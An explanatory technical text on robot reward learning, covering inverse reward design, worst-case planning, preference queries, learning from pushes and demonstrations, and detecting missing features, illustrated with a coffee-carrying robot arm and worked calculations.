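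With that reference point, the robot stays put whenever every route has a negative worst case. If the laptop blocks the whole table, the arm keeps the coffee, even if the −20 weight has only a 1% probability and the trip would be worth 9.8 points on average. A kitchen contains dozens of objects that no test table had, and a robot that is pessimistic enough may find no acceptable route past them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related drawback that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. They expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

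Another choice is to compare each path with the robot's typical behaviour in training. This worked best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. It would be a less natural choice for a robot arm trained at a bare laboratory table and then used in a crowded kitchen.

### The lava experiments

The main experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared robots that took the proxy literally with robots that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning, based on the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

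In the simplest version, the robot moved on a grid and had a feature for each kind of ground, including lava. As in the laptop example, any lava weight explained the proxy equally well. In a second version, two sensors each identified the ground. They gave matching readings throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The proxy did not show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The method reliably avoided lava in these two versions.

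Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the kind of ground. The designer's rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with nothing for lava. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these raw readings. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because weights that penalized lava's unusual readings explained the proxy as well as the fitted weights.

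In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Both kinds of robot did worse, since the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. This version most resembles a real arm. If the vision system sorts everything into "mug", "person" and "table", it may label a laptop as part of the table, and the reward estimate then includes no uncertainty about the laptop. An engineer who wants the arm to be careful near unfamiliar objects should base the inference on readings in which those objects still look unfamiliar.

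The researchers drew the proxy rewards at random in the simple versions of the experiments and set them by hand in the others. Nobody designed a reward by trial and error, so the results test the inference and the planning but not the model of the designer.

### A worst case without a designer model

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning but replace the prior and the designer model with a single number, r. This is the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward in the situations that a known reference policy visits. Their algorithm trains a policy for the worst reward that has this correlation. Apart from constants, it maximizes

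r·E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) · √(D − E[R̃]²)

Here R̃ is the proxy, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, E is the average under the new policy, and D measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's. The second term has about half the weight of the first at r = 0.9 and about 1.7 times the weight at r = 0.5, so the robot stays closer to its earlier behavior when the engineer trusts the proxy less.

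The correlation places no limit on the intended reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is infinitely bad. If the reference policy had only run on tables without a laptop, planning for the worst case would rule out carrying coffee over a laptop. It would also rule out almost anything else new in someone's kitchen, possibly including the detour around the laptop.

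In five simulated environments, the method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier one that also stays close to the reference policy but relies on a single fixed proxy. A version for linear rewards shows which feature weights produce the worst case, and an engineer could use this to decide what to test next. But the engineer still has to guess r, because measuring it would require the intended reward.

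### One reward for each table

Inverse reward design can also make the engineer's job easier. Instead of looking for one reward that works everywhere, the engineer writes a separate proxy w̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ, and the robot combines them:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

This would help with the desk and the dining table, where no single laptop weight worked for both while a handover earned 10 points. The engineer can write a weight of 1.5 for the desk and 2 for the dining table, and keep 1.5 for the narrow counter, where the arm should wait. Each proxy is evidence only for the behaviour it produces in its own setting. A reward with 13 points for a handover and a laptop weight of 2 produces all three behaviours, so the posterior favours rewards like it, although the engineer never wrote one. If the handover had to stay at 10 points, no reward would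 produce all three behaviours, and combining the proxies would not help.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tested the approach with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who tuned rewards for a simulated seven-jointed arm near a person and a vase. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret (the intended reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Treating the jointly designed reward as evidence also reduced its regret, though not to the level of separate design. These results give some support for inverse reward design with human designers.

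Further grid-world studies varied the number and difficulty of the environments and found smaller gains, with 25.7% less design time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The advantage disappeared when every environment contained all five, because the designer still had to balance them all at once. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in design time was not significant.

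Participants in all these studies saw the desired path and adjusted the reward weights with sliders until the robot reproduced it. An engineer designing rewards for a robot at a real kitchen table also has to decide what the desired path is, which may take longer than adjusting the weights. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so the studies don't show how well separate design works with worst-case planning.

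Multiplying the evidence from several proxies can give a badly wrong answer when they conflict. Suppose candidate A gives the first proxy a likelihood of 0.9999 and the second 0.0001, and candidate B does the reverse. Candidate C gives both a likelihood of 0.02. The products are about 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0004, so C gets a probability of 67% even though it explains neither proxy well. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that a robot should become less certain when proxies conflict.

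The method simulates robots that follow each of two proxy rewards, mixes the resulting behaviours in random proportions, and infers a reward that explains each mixture. A robot that follows any reward inferred this way earns at least as much of the intended reward as one that follows the worse proxy. A more cautious variant also mixes the proxies' weights on individual features, which allows for each proxy being wrong about a different feature.

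A toy kitchen example shows the drawback of the extra caution. One proxy gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. The basic method makes dough because the top-scoring item under each proxy is made from it. The cautious variant leaves the flour alone in case the person wants neither cake nor toast. This wastes the person's time if the proxies are roughly right, but it keeps the flour available if both are wrong.

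### Asking about rewards and choosing test tables

A finished proxy reward shows which behaviour the designer liked best, but little about what they thought of the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that books flights. It picks the right flight, a $7 daytime nonstop, so its owner stops revising the reward and never reveals how much she dislikes overnight flights. If she has to choose between a reward that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight, and she chooses the second, her choice shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

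Their algorithm asks a series of such questions, each with a small set of candidate rewards, and updates the posterior after each answer. It looks for the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w*) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer is hard to predict. The second penalises questions where the designer's answer would look almost random even to a robot that knew the intended reward.

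In tests with 20 features, as few as five small questions, even chosen at random, led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Choosing the questions by information gain helped further. But the tests simulated designers with the same formula and β that the inference assumed, so real designers' answers might be less informative. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that questions about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from it. For example, on a table without a laptop, every candidate laptop weight produces the same path.

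*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by having the robot propose the environment in which the engineer's next proxy should be most informative. In the laptop example, a bare table would leave the two candidate weights at 50% each. A laptop in the way would separate them, because a weight of 0 leads to the short path and a weight of −20 leads to the detour. The algorithm would therefore propose the table with the laptop, and the engineer would see the robot carry coffee over the keyboard under the current reward before that happened in anyone's home.

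He and Dragan tested this method on a simplified driving task, in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane. They compared the environments it proposed with random ones and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to the best rewards. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. When tested on new roads, the rewards they designed using the proposed environments led to the fewest faults, such as collisions and driving off the road. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the road had only two other cars, but the current reward still caused a crash.

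Each round requires planning a path for every sampled set of weights in every candidate environment. With 1,000 sets of weights and 100 tables, that is 100,000 plans, which is feasible with a fast path planner but not if each plan requires training a policy. The environments also have to come from a simulator or a collection that covers what the robot will encounter later. If the simulator has no laptops, the algorithm can't propose a table with one.

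## Refining the estimate with corrections, demonstrations and choices

An engineer's proxy reward is compatible with many possible intended rewards, and the person who drinks the coffee can help narrow them down. That person might guide the arm through a handover, push it away from the laptop, choose between two motions on a screen, or press the stop button. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same model can be used to interpret all of this feedback, so a robot can combine it in a single reward estimate.

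### One model for many kinds of input

The model treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a robot motion, and the person is more likely to choose an option if its motion earns more of the intended reward:

P(c | w) = exp( β·R(ξ_c) ) / Σ exp( β·R(ξ_c′) )

Here c is the chosen option, ξ_c is the motion it corresponds to, and R is the total reward of that motion under the weights w. The sum covers every option c′ the person could have chosen. As in inverse reward design, a higher β means more reliable choices. Inverse reward design is one case of this model, in which the options are the proxy rewards a designer could write.

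To use the model, an engineer has to decide what the options were and which motion goes with each.

| Input | Options | Motion for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference query | The two motions on the screen | The motion itself |
| Demonstration | Every motion the person could have shown | The motion itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push possible at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
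| Stop button | Press it, or leave the arm running | Staying at the stopping point, or finishing the planned path |
| Praise or criticism | Two buttons | What the arm did for praise, what the person expected for criticism |

If somebody lowers the mug by 5 cm halfway along its path, the robot spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points and keeps both ends of the path fixed. It then compares this path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. For a demonstration, the comparison requires a sum over so many motions that programs usually approximate it.

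Only a preference query shows the person all the options. For the other inputs, the engineer has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and a wrong guess can distort the estimate. In the example of the table where the short path crosses a laptop, that path is worth 10 points if the laptop weight is 0 and −10 if it is −20. Stopping is worth 0. With β = 0.1, the person presses stop with a probability of 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so a stop raises the probability that the weight is −20 from 50% to 73%. Leaving the arm running lowers it to 27%. Lowering it makes sense if the person was watching, but someone on a video call may not have noticed the arm, in which case they didn't choose to leave it running.

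### One update

Suppose the robot has two candidate weightings. One puts more weight on keeping away from the laptop, the other puts more on a short path, and each starts at 50%. The robot shows the person a detour and a direct route. The detour scores 2 points more than the direct route under the laptop weighting and 1 point less under the short-path weighting. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to

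P(detour | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the detour's reward minus the direct route's. The probability of choosing the detour is therefore 0.88 under the laptop weighting and 0.27 under the short-path weighting. The person picks the detour, and Bayes' rule gives the laptop weighting a new probability of

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 77%

If the person had picked the direct route, the probability of the laptop weighting would have fallen to 14%. When several inputs are independent once the weights are known, the robot multiplies their probabilities, and each kind of input can have its own β. A second choice with the same gaps and answer would raise the probability of the laptop weighting to 91%.

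Jeon and colleagues illustrate such a combination with a robot arm that must move efficiently while staying at suitable distances from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate weightings. A proxy reward that works in two training scenes rules out many of them, but some of the rest produce bad paths in two new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison leaves only weightings that produce the right path in all four scenes. The calculation treats each input as a hard constraint, so a single mistaken answer would invalidate the result.

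### Choosing the next question

A robot that can choose its own preference queries should pick ones whose answers will change its estimate. The usual measure is information gain, the same one that Mindermann and colleagues used for questions about reward functions:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[ H(w | q) ] = H(q) − E[ H(q | w) ]

Here q is the person's answer and H is entropy, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first expression is the average drop in uncertainty about the weights once the robot has the answer. The second equals the first and is easier to compute, because the robot only has to predict answers.

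In the example above, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the two weightings and has 0.70 bits left on average after the answer, an information gain of 0.30 bits. Other questions would give larger or smaller gains.

| Question | Gap under laptop weighting | Gap under short-path weighting | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical motions | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A good motion and a clumsy one | +6 | +4 | Under 0.01 bits |
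| The detour and the direct route | +2 | −1 | 0.30 bits |
| A wide detour and a very direct route | +4 | −4 | 0.87 bits |

Asking a person to choose between two nearly identical motions is useless because they can only guess, and offering a clumsy motion as one of the options is almost as useless because the robot can already predict the choice.

An older method, volume removal, chooses questions only by how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the same motion twice gets the highest possible score under that method. In the paper's example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 about a real arm. People found the questions chosen by information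 gain easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour.

The robot can also offer "about equal" as an answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, at the setting they used, a person who values two motions equally gives that answer 46% of the time instead of having to pick one at random. Simulated people made fewer wrong choices with this option.

Computing the best sequence of questions is too hard, so these robots choose one question at a time. The 2019 paper includes a proof that this is nearly as good as the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper from the same group, withdraws that guarantee, although the method still did well in experiments.

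### Finding what the demonstrations missed

It is hard to guide an arm while keeping track of the mug's tilt, its height, the laptop and another person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study what happens when a demonstrator neglects one of these. They give each feature its own reliability βᵢ:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ·wᵢ·φᵢ(ξ) )

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability. If it is close to zero for the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the mug level. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate these explanations. A feature is underspecified if it matters to the person but the teaching so far has given little information about it.

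The method, published in May 2026, looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the mug's average distance from the laptop is 12, 35, 20, 48 and 15 cm, and its average tilt is 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 degrees. The person seems to have controlled the tilt but not the distance. The two variances, 230 square centimetres and 0.7 square degrees, can't be compared directly, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies when it is attended to and when it is ignored. If a variance of 230 is six times as likely when demonstrators ignore the laptop as when they attend to it, a 50% probability that the person ignored it rises to 86%.

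The program does this for every possible set of neglected features. Four features give 16 such sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then reports that it is uncertain how to handle a feature such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. The final calculation uses a high β for the laptop distance in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and the reverse for the other features.

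In simulation, this recovered the intended reward faster than requests about random features did. An underspecified feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the learned reward was already good before any request, because motions that did well on the other features also tended to stay low.

Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they got either no guidance, a view of the robot's current behaviour, or an explanation that named the neglected feature. With the explanation, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on a scale that spans the range of rewards in the test motions. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after a view of the robot's behaviour. These changes are small, and most of the benefit depended on the separate β values. Without them, quality fell by 0.017 even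 with the explanation. When all three conditions used them, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by justifying an assumption about what the person paid attention to. It always named the right feature, so the results don't test the detection method.

The explanation didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

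### Aiming questions at the gaps

Requesting more demonstrations means more work for someone who has already struggled to give them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, which followed in October 2026, Merker and colleagues instead use the same diagnosis to choose preference queries.

Most earlier methods start from the estimate the demonstrations produced. If the mug happened to pass close to the laptop several times, that estimate may give a fairly high probability that the laptop doesn't matter, and the first few questions only correct the mistake. The October method adjusts the estimate before asking any questions. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, makes every weight equally likely for underspecified ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so choosing questions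 by information gain yields pairs of motions that differ in those features.

The researchers tested this on the simulated coffee scene and on one where an arm carries a utensil near a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the reshaped estimate led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot wrongly diagnoses a well-taught feature as underspecified, however, it discards what it had learned about that feature and starts out worse until the answers replace it.

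Each question can come with an explanation, such as a request to focus on the distance to the laptop. In simulation, explanations helped at first, but when only one feature was underspecified, the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, so when one weight grows, the others may have to shrink. Suppose the true weights on four features are 0.5 each. If answers about the laptop alone push its weight up to 0.9, three equal weights on the other features can be at most 0.25 each. The person was asked to ignore everything except the laptop, so their answers provide no evidence that 0.9 is too high relative to the weight on keeping the mug level. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but they have not tested when to do so.

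Twelve people tried the method on simulated motions in the coffee scene, answering 10 questions for each of two neglected features. The reshaped estimate and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier, clarified their purpose and lowered the workload. However, people didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant liked balancing the features personally, which the explanations discouraged. As in the May study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, and an incorrect one would probably reduce these gains.

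### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push on the arm usually changes several features at once. Moving the mug 20 cm away from the laptop may also lengthen the path and bring the mug closer to the person, so the robot may conclude that the person likes having hot coffee nearby. Earlier researchers reduced this problem by updating only the feature that changed most.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the arm's motion fixed and letting the person move the objects. The person watches a virtual replay and drags the laptop until the motion is acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture don't change, only the laptop's new position can explain why the motion became acceptable.

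In one test, a cup that the arm didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. Models trained on corrections to the arm learned to avoid both objects. When the laptop was moved away from the cup in the training examples, one model that used hand-designed measurements, such as each object's position relative to the gripper, learned to avoid only the laptop. Models that learned such relations themselves avoided too wide an area.

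Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves and have yet to study how other people would edit a scene. So far the method learns which places to avoid, and they leave how to weigh that preference against others to future work. The method also depends on people editing the scene in response to the robot, but in a real kitchen someone may move a laptop because its battery is low.

### Evidence in the room

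People also leave evidence about their preferences without trying to teach anything. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. The written reward covers only reaching the door, so the robot would take the shortest path and break the vase. But somebody has been living in the room, and they would probably have broken the vase by now if they hadn't cared about it.

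Their algorithm considers what a person with each possible reward might have done in the past, and favours rewards that make the room's present state likely:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past actions | w), over every past that ends in s₀

Here s₀ is the state of the room when the robot starts. For the coffee arm, s₀ could include the rings that mugs have left on a table. Suppose there are ten rings, none of them near the laptop. If someone who didn't care would put a mug near the laptop 20% of the time, the chance that they would leave all ten rings elsewhere is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If someone careful would never put a mug there, seeing the rings raises a 50% belief that the person is careful to 90%. This assumes that the laptop is always in the same place and that nobody has wiped the table.

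The evidence is weak if the person rarely had a chance to act differently. If the laptop sits in a corner where only 1% of mugs would end up anyway, the same ten rings raise the belief from 50% to just 53%. Likewise, in the researchers' tests, a vase far from the person's usual route gave little evidence of whether they cared about it.

A room can also contain things its owner doesn't want, so a robot may infer from a mess that tidiness has no value, even if the owner has just asked it to clean up. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the inferred reward to the written one, with an adjustable weight, and say it would be better to ask the person when the two conflict. Their tests used small grid worlds in which the robot knew the result of every action. A robot in a home would have to learn many of those results first.

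### Errors and biases of human teachers

The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes, but it usually treats them as independent. Suppose the camera angle makes the detour look safer than it is, and the person picks it in five questions like the one above. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the laptop weighting by about 3.3, so after five answers the robot gives that weighting a probability of 99.7%, even if the same illusion caused all five. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

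#### Rewards about the future

Some people use rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. They could give positive or negative rewards at any time, either in general or about a particular object. The learning algorithm applied each reward to what the robot had just done, but 15 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress toward a cake, so they were probably suggesting that the robot pick it up.

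About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing well. Some thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Seventeen of the 18 players still taught it the task, so these habits don't make rewards useless, at least in a small simulated kitchen.

One remedy is to give people a separate way to offer guidance, such as pointing at the mug. Another is to model how often they praise bad behaviour as well as good. Suppose someone praises 90% of good handovers and 50% of bad ones, and criticises the rest. If a handover was equally likely to be good or bad, praise raises the probability that it was good to only 64%, whereas criticism lowers it to 17%. Such a model also helps when people judge a robot against their expectations. For example, someone who has seen the arm spill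 three times may praise it for arriving with half a cup.

#### False beliefs about the robot

People may also misjudge what the robot can do. Someone who thinks the arm always spills when it moves fast may give fast deliveries low ratings, and the robot may infer that the person likes slow ones. Lang and colleagues analyse a different case, in which evaluators are wrong about what happened.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, jointly infer a person's reward and beliefs about the robot. In an online study, people rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could carry an umbrella, but that made a spill more likely. One group saw a humanoid robot and another a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but people expected it to spill more. They also cared more about the humanoid getting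 wet (an average answer of 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the wheeled robot). The method correctly inferred this difference in concern from the ratings, but a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite.

The groups were small. Inferring beliefs as well as rewards also gives the robot more ways to explain the same ratings. A low rating for a fast delivery could reflect a fear of spills or a dislike of speed. Gong and Zhang acknowledge this ambiguity, and their method reduces it only through its starting assumptions. It may often be easier to show people what the robot can do before asking them to rate it.

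#### Tiredness

Because people won't answer questions forever, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative total. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, only the last two of the four questions in the earlier table would be worth asking. The penalty can be higher for questions that take longer or resemble ones the person has already answered.

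Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time. The value of a bit also depends on what it is about, since a tenth of a bit about the laptop may prevent an expensive accident, while the same amount about path length may save half a second.

People don't always give less feedback as they tire. In the cake study, people gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they saw that the robot was learning. But they were playing a short game for money, and a person who wants coffee every morning may be less patient.

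### Effort and information

The answer to a question with two options can provide at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of motions, so it can provide much more. A perfectly reliable choice among 1,000 equally likely motions would provide about 10 bits.

| Input | Effort | Information | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | High; the person guides the whole motion | High at first, for features the person attended to | Neglect or indifference |
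| Push on the arm | Low, but the person has to be within reach | Moderate, mostly about one part of the path | Several features change together |
| Preference query | Low; the person watches two motions | At most 1 bit | Which difference decided the choice |
| Stop button | Very low | At most 1 bit | What was wrong |
| Praise or criticism | Very low | At most 1 bit | Past action or future advice |
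| Environment edit | Moderate; so far it needs a virtual scene | Moderate, about one object | Whether the robot was the reason |
| State of the room | None | Often low | Whether the person had a chance to do otherwise |

Demonstrations take mainly physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared people who answered questions with explanations in October to people who had guided an arm in the May study. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the two groups were made up of different people, with 12 in each.

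Demonstrations can also mislead in ways that answers do not, because people may not want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Someone who swings their own mug over the laptop every morning may not want a robot to do the same.

It usually makes sense to start with a demonstration and then ask questions. Bıyık and colleagues argue that a demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, while the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. In their simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between demonstrations and comparisons in grid worlds, and it also did best with demonstrations early and comparisons later.

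Starting with more demonstrations can slow learning. On the simulated arm, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three than with one. Good demonstrations were harder to give there than in the other tasks, and three poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. For the coffee arm, one careful demonstration followed by about ten questions is a reasonable starting point. Pushes and stops add evidence once the arm is in use.

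## Noticing that the reward depends on something the robot does not represent

A demonstration and ten questions may determine the weights on the four features in the coffee scene, but the person may care about something none of the four measures. The methods of Merker and colleagues can find a neglected feature only if it is already on the robot's list. If it isn't, the usual inference still produces a result, and nothing in that result shows that it is wrong.

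### A rug that isn't on the list

Suppose the person has moved to an armchair, and the arm must carry the mug over a pale rug to reach them. The mug drips, and drops splash more when they fall from higher, so the person pushes the arm down as it crosses the rug. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for the rug.

A common way to learn from a push is to move the weights in the direction in which the push changed the features:

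w ← w + α[φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path)]

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the planned path has 20 points, all 30 cm above the level of the table, so the heights add up to 6 m. The push lowers the total to 5 m, and with α = 0.5, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.5. That weight applies at every point of every later path, so the arm now carries the mug low over the table as well, where it may knock over a glass.

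Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1 however badly they all fit. Suppose two candidate weightings start out equally likely, and the push has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.09 under the second. The first ends up at 91%. It also ends up at 91% if those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001, although neither weighting then explains the push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that such methods infer which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is. Planning for the worst case has the same problem, since none of the sampled rewards includes a term for a rug.

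### Testing whether any weighting explains a push

Bobu and colleagues propose a remedy based on effort. Someone who only wants the mug lower will usually push roughly straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the mug also drops a little, they probably wanted something else. In the paper's main example, a person pushes the arm away from their body, and a robot with no feature for distance to people wrongly learns to stay close to the table.

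After each push u, the robot works out u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. It then estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, from the wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of independent directions in which a push can act. A real arm measures a push as a torque on each joint, but this example uses forces in three directions, so k is 3. If somebody pushes with 20 N sideways and 10 N down, and height is the only feature that changes, the gentlest equivalent is 10 N straight down. The estimate is 3/(2 × 400), or about 0.004. If the sideways force were 2 N, the estimate would be 3/(2 × 4), or about 0.4, which is 100 times higher.

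To interpret these numbers, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. They computed β̂ for each push, both with the relevant feature on the robot's list and without it. The results show how likely a given β̂ is in each case, so the robot can calculate p, the probability that its features explain a new push. In simplified form, the update becomes

w ← w + α·p·[φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path)]

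At p = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. At p = 0.1, the push over the rug would lower the height weight to −0.05 instead of −0.5.

Unfortunately, p would probably be high in that case. The person pushed straight down, which is the gentlest way to lower the mug, so the existing height feature explains the push very well.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the test to whole demonstrations, which may reveal more. The robot estimates the weights and β together. If low values of β are the most likely under every weighting, its list of features is probably incomplete. The researchers fix the length of the weight vector because doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling β.

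Suppose the robot compares three paths. One is low throughout, one is high throughout, and one is high over the table but low over the rug. Their total heights are 0, 2 and 1 units. The robot considers only two possible rewards, which add or subtract one point per unit of height. The person demonstrates the path that is low only over the rug. Under either reward, a careful teacher with β = 5 would choose that path with a probability of 0.7%, while someone choosing at random, with β = 0, would choose it with a probability of 33%. If the two values of β were equally likely before the demonstration, β = 0 has a probability of 98% after it. People rarely guide a robot arm at random, so a plausible explanation is that the robot's rewards lack a feature the person cares about.

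### How well the test works

In the 2020 experiments, 12 people guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low under every weighting, because no feature measured the cup's distance from the person.

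The test also made both kinds of mistake. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and the test gave high confidence that the demonstrators cared about the laptop. The opposite mistake occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the tabletop immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations fitted less well than they should have, even though height was on the list. All 12 demonstrations together did lead to the right weights.

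In the 2018 user study of learning from pushes, another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot's paths were significantly closer to the desired ones with the test than with ordinary updates (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). With the test, people also noticed fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the push was meant to correct.

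A longer feature list makes the test less sensitive, because a robot that can represent more rewards is more likely to have one that explains any single push. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a robot would need many more inputs to rule out every reward it can represent.

### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot detects that a feature may be missing, it can ask the person for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the person teach the missing feature separately instead of giving more demonstrations of the whole task. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), by the same researchers, gives the fullest account. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short motions that start where the feature is strongest and end where it is absent. For the rug, the person could hold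 the mug high over the middle and move it down or out past the edge, then repeat in other directions.

The person only has to give the robot the order of the points on a trace, not their feature values. Each point should have a higher feature value than every later point. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 points, which gives 465 ordered pairs per trace and 4,650 from ten traces. A small neural network learns from these pairs to give every state a value. The difference between two states' values sets the probability that the first ranks above the second, by the same formula as for preference queries.

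Training pushes this probability towards 1 when the first state comes earlier than the second on the same trace, and towards 0.5 when both states are starting points or both are end points, so that the two get equal values. Without this second rule, the network could order each trace correctly but give the middle of the rug a value of 3 on one trace and 30 on another.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to update only that weight. As a result, the push over the rug no longer changes the weight on height.

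Height above the table and distance from a laptop needed only about four traces each. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces and still lost some detail.

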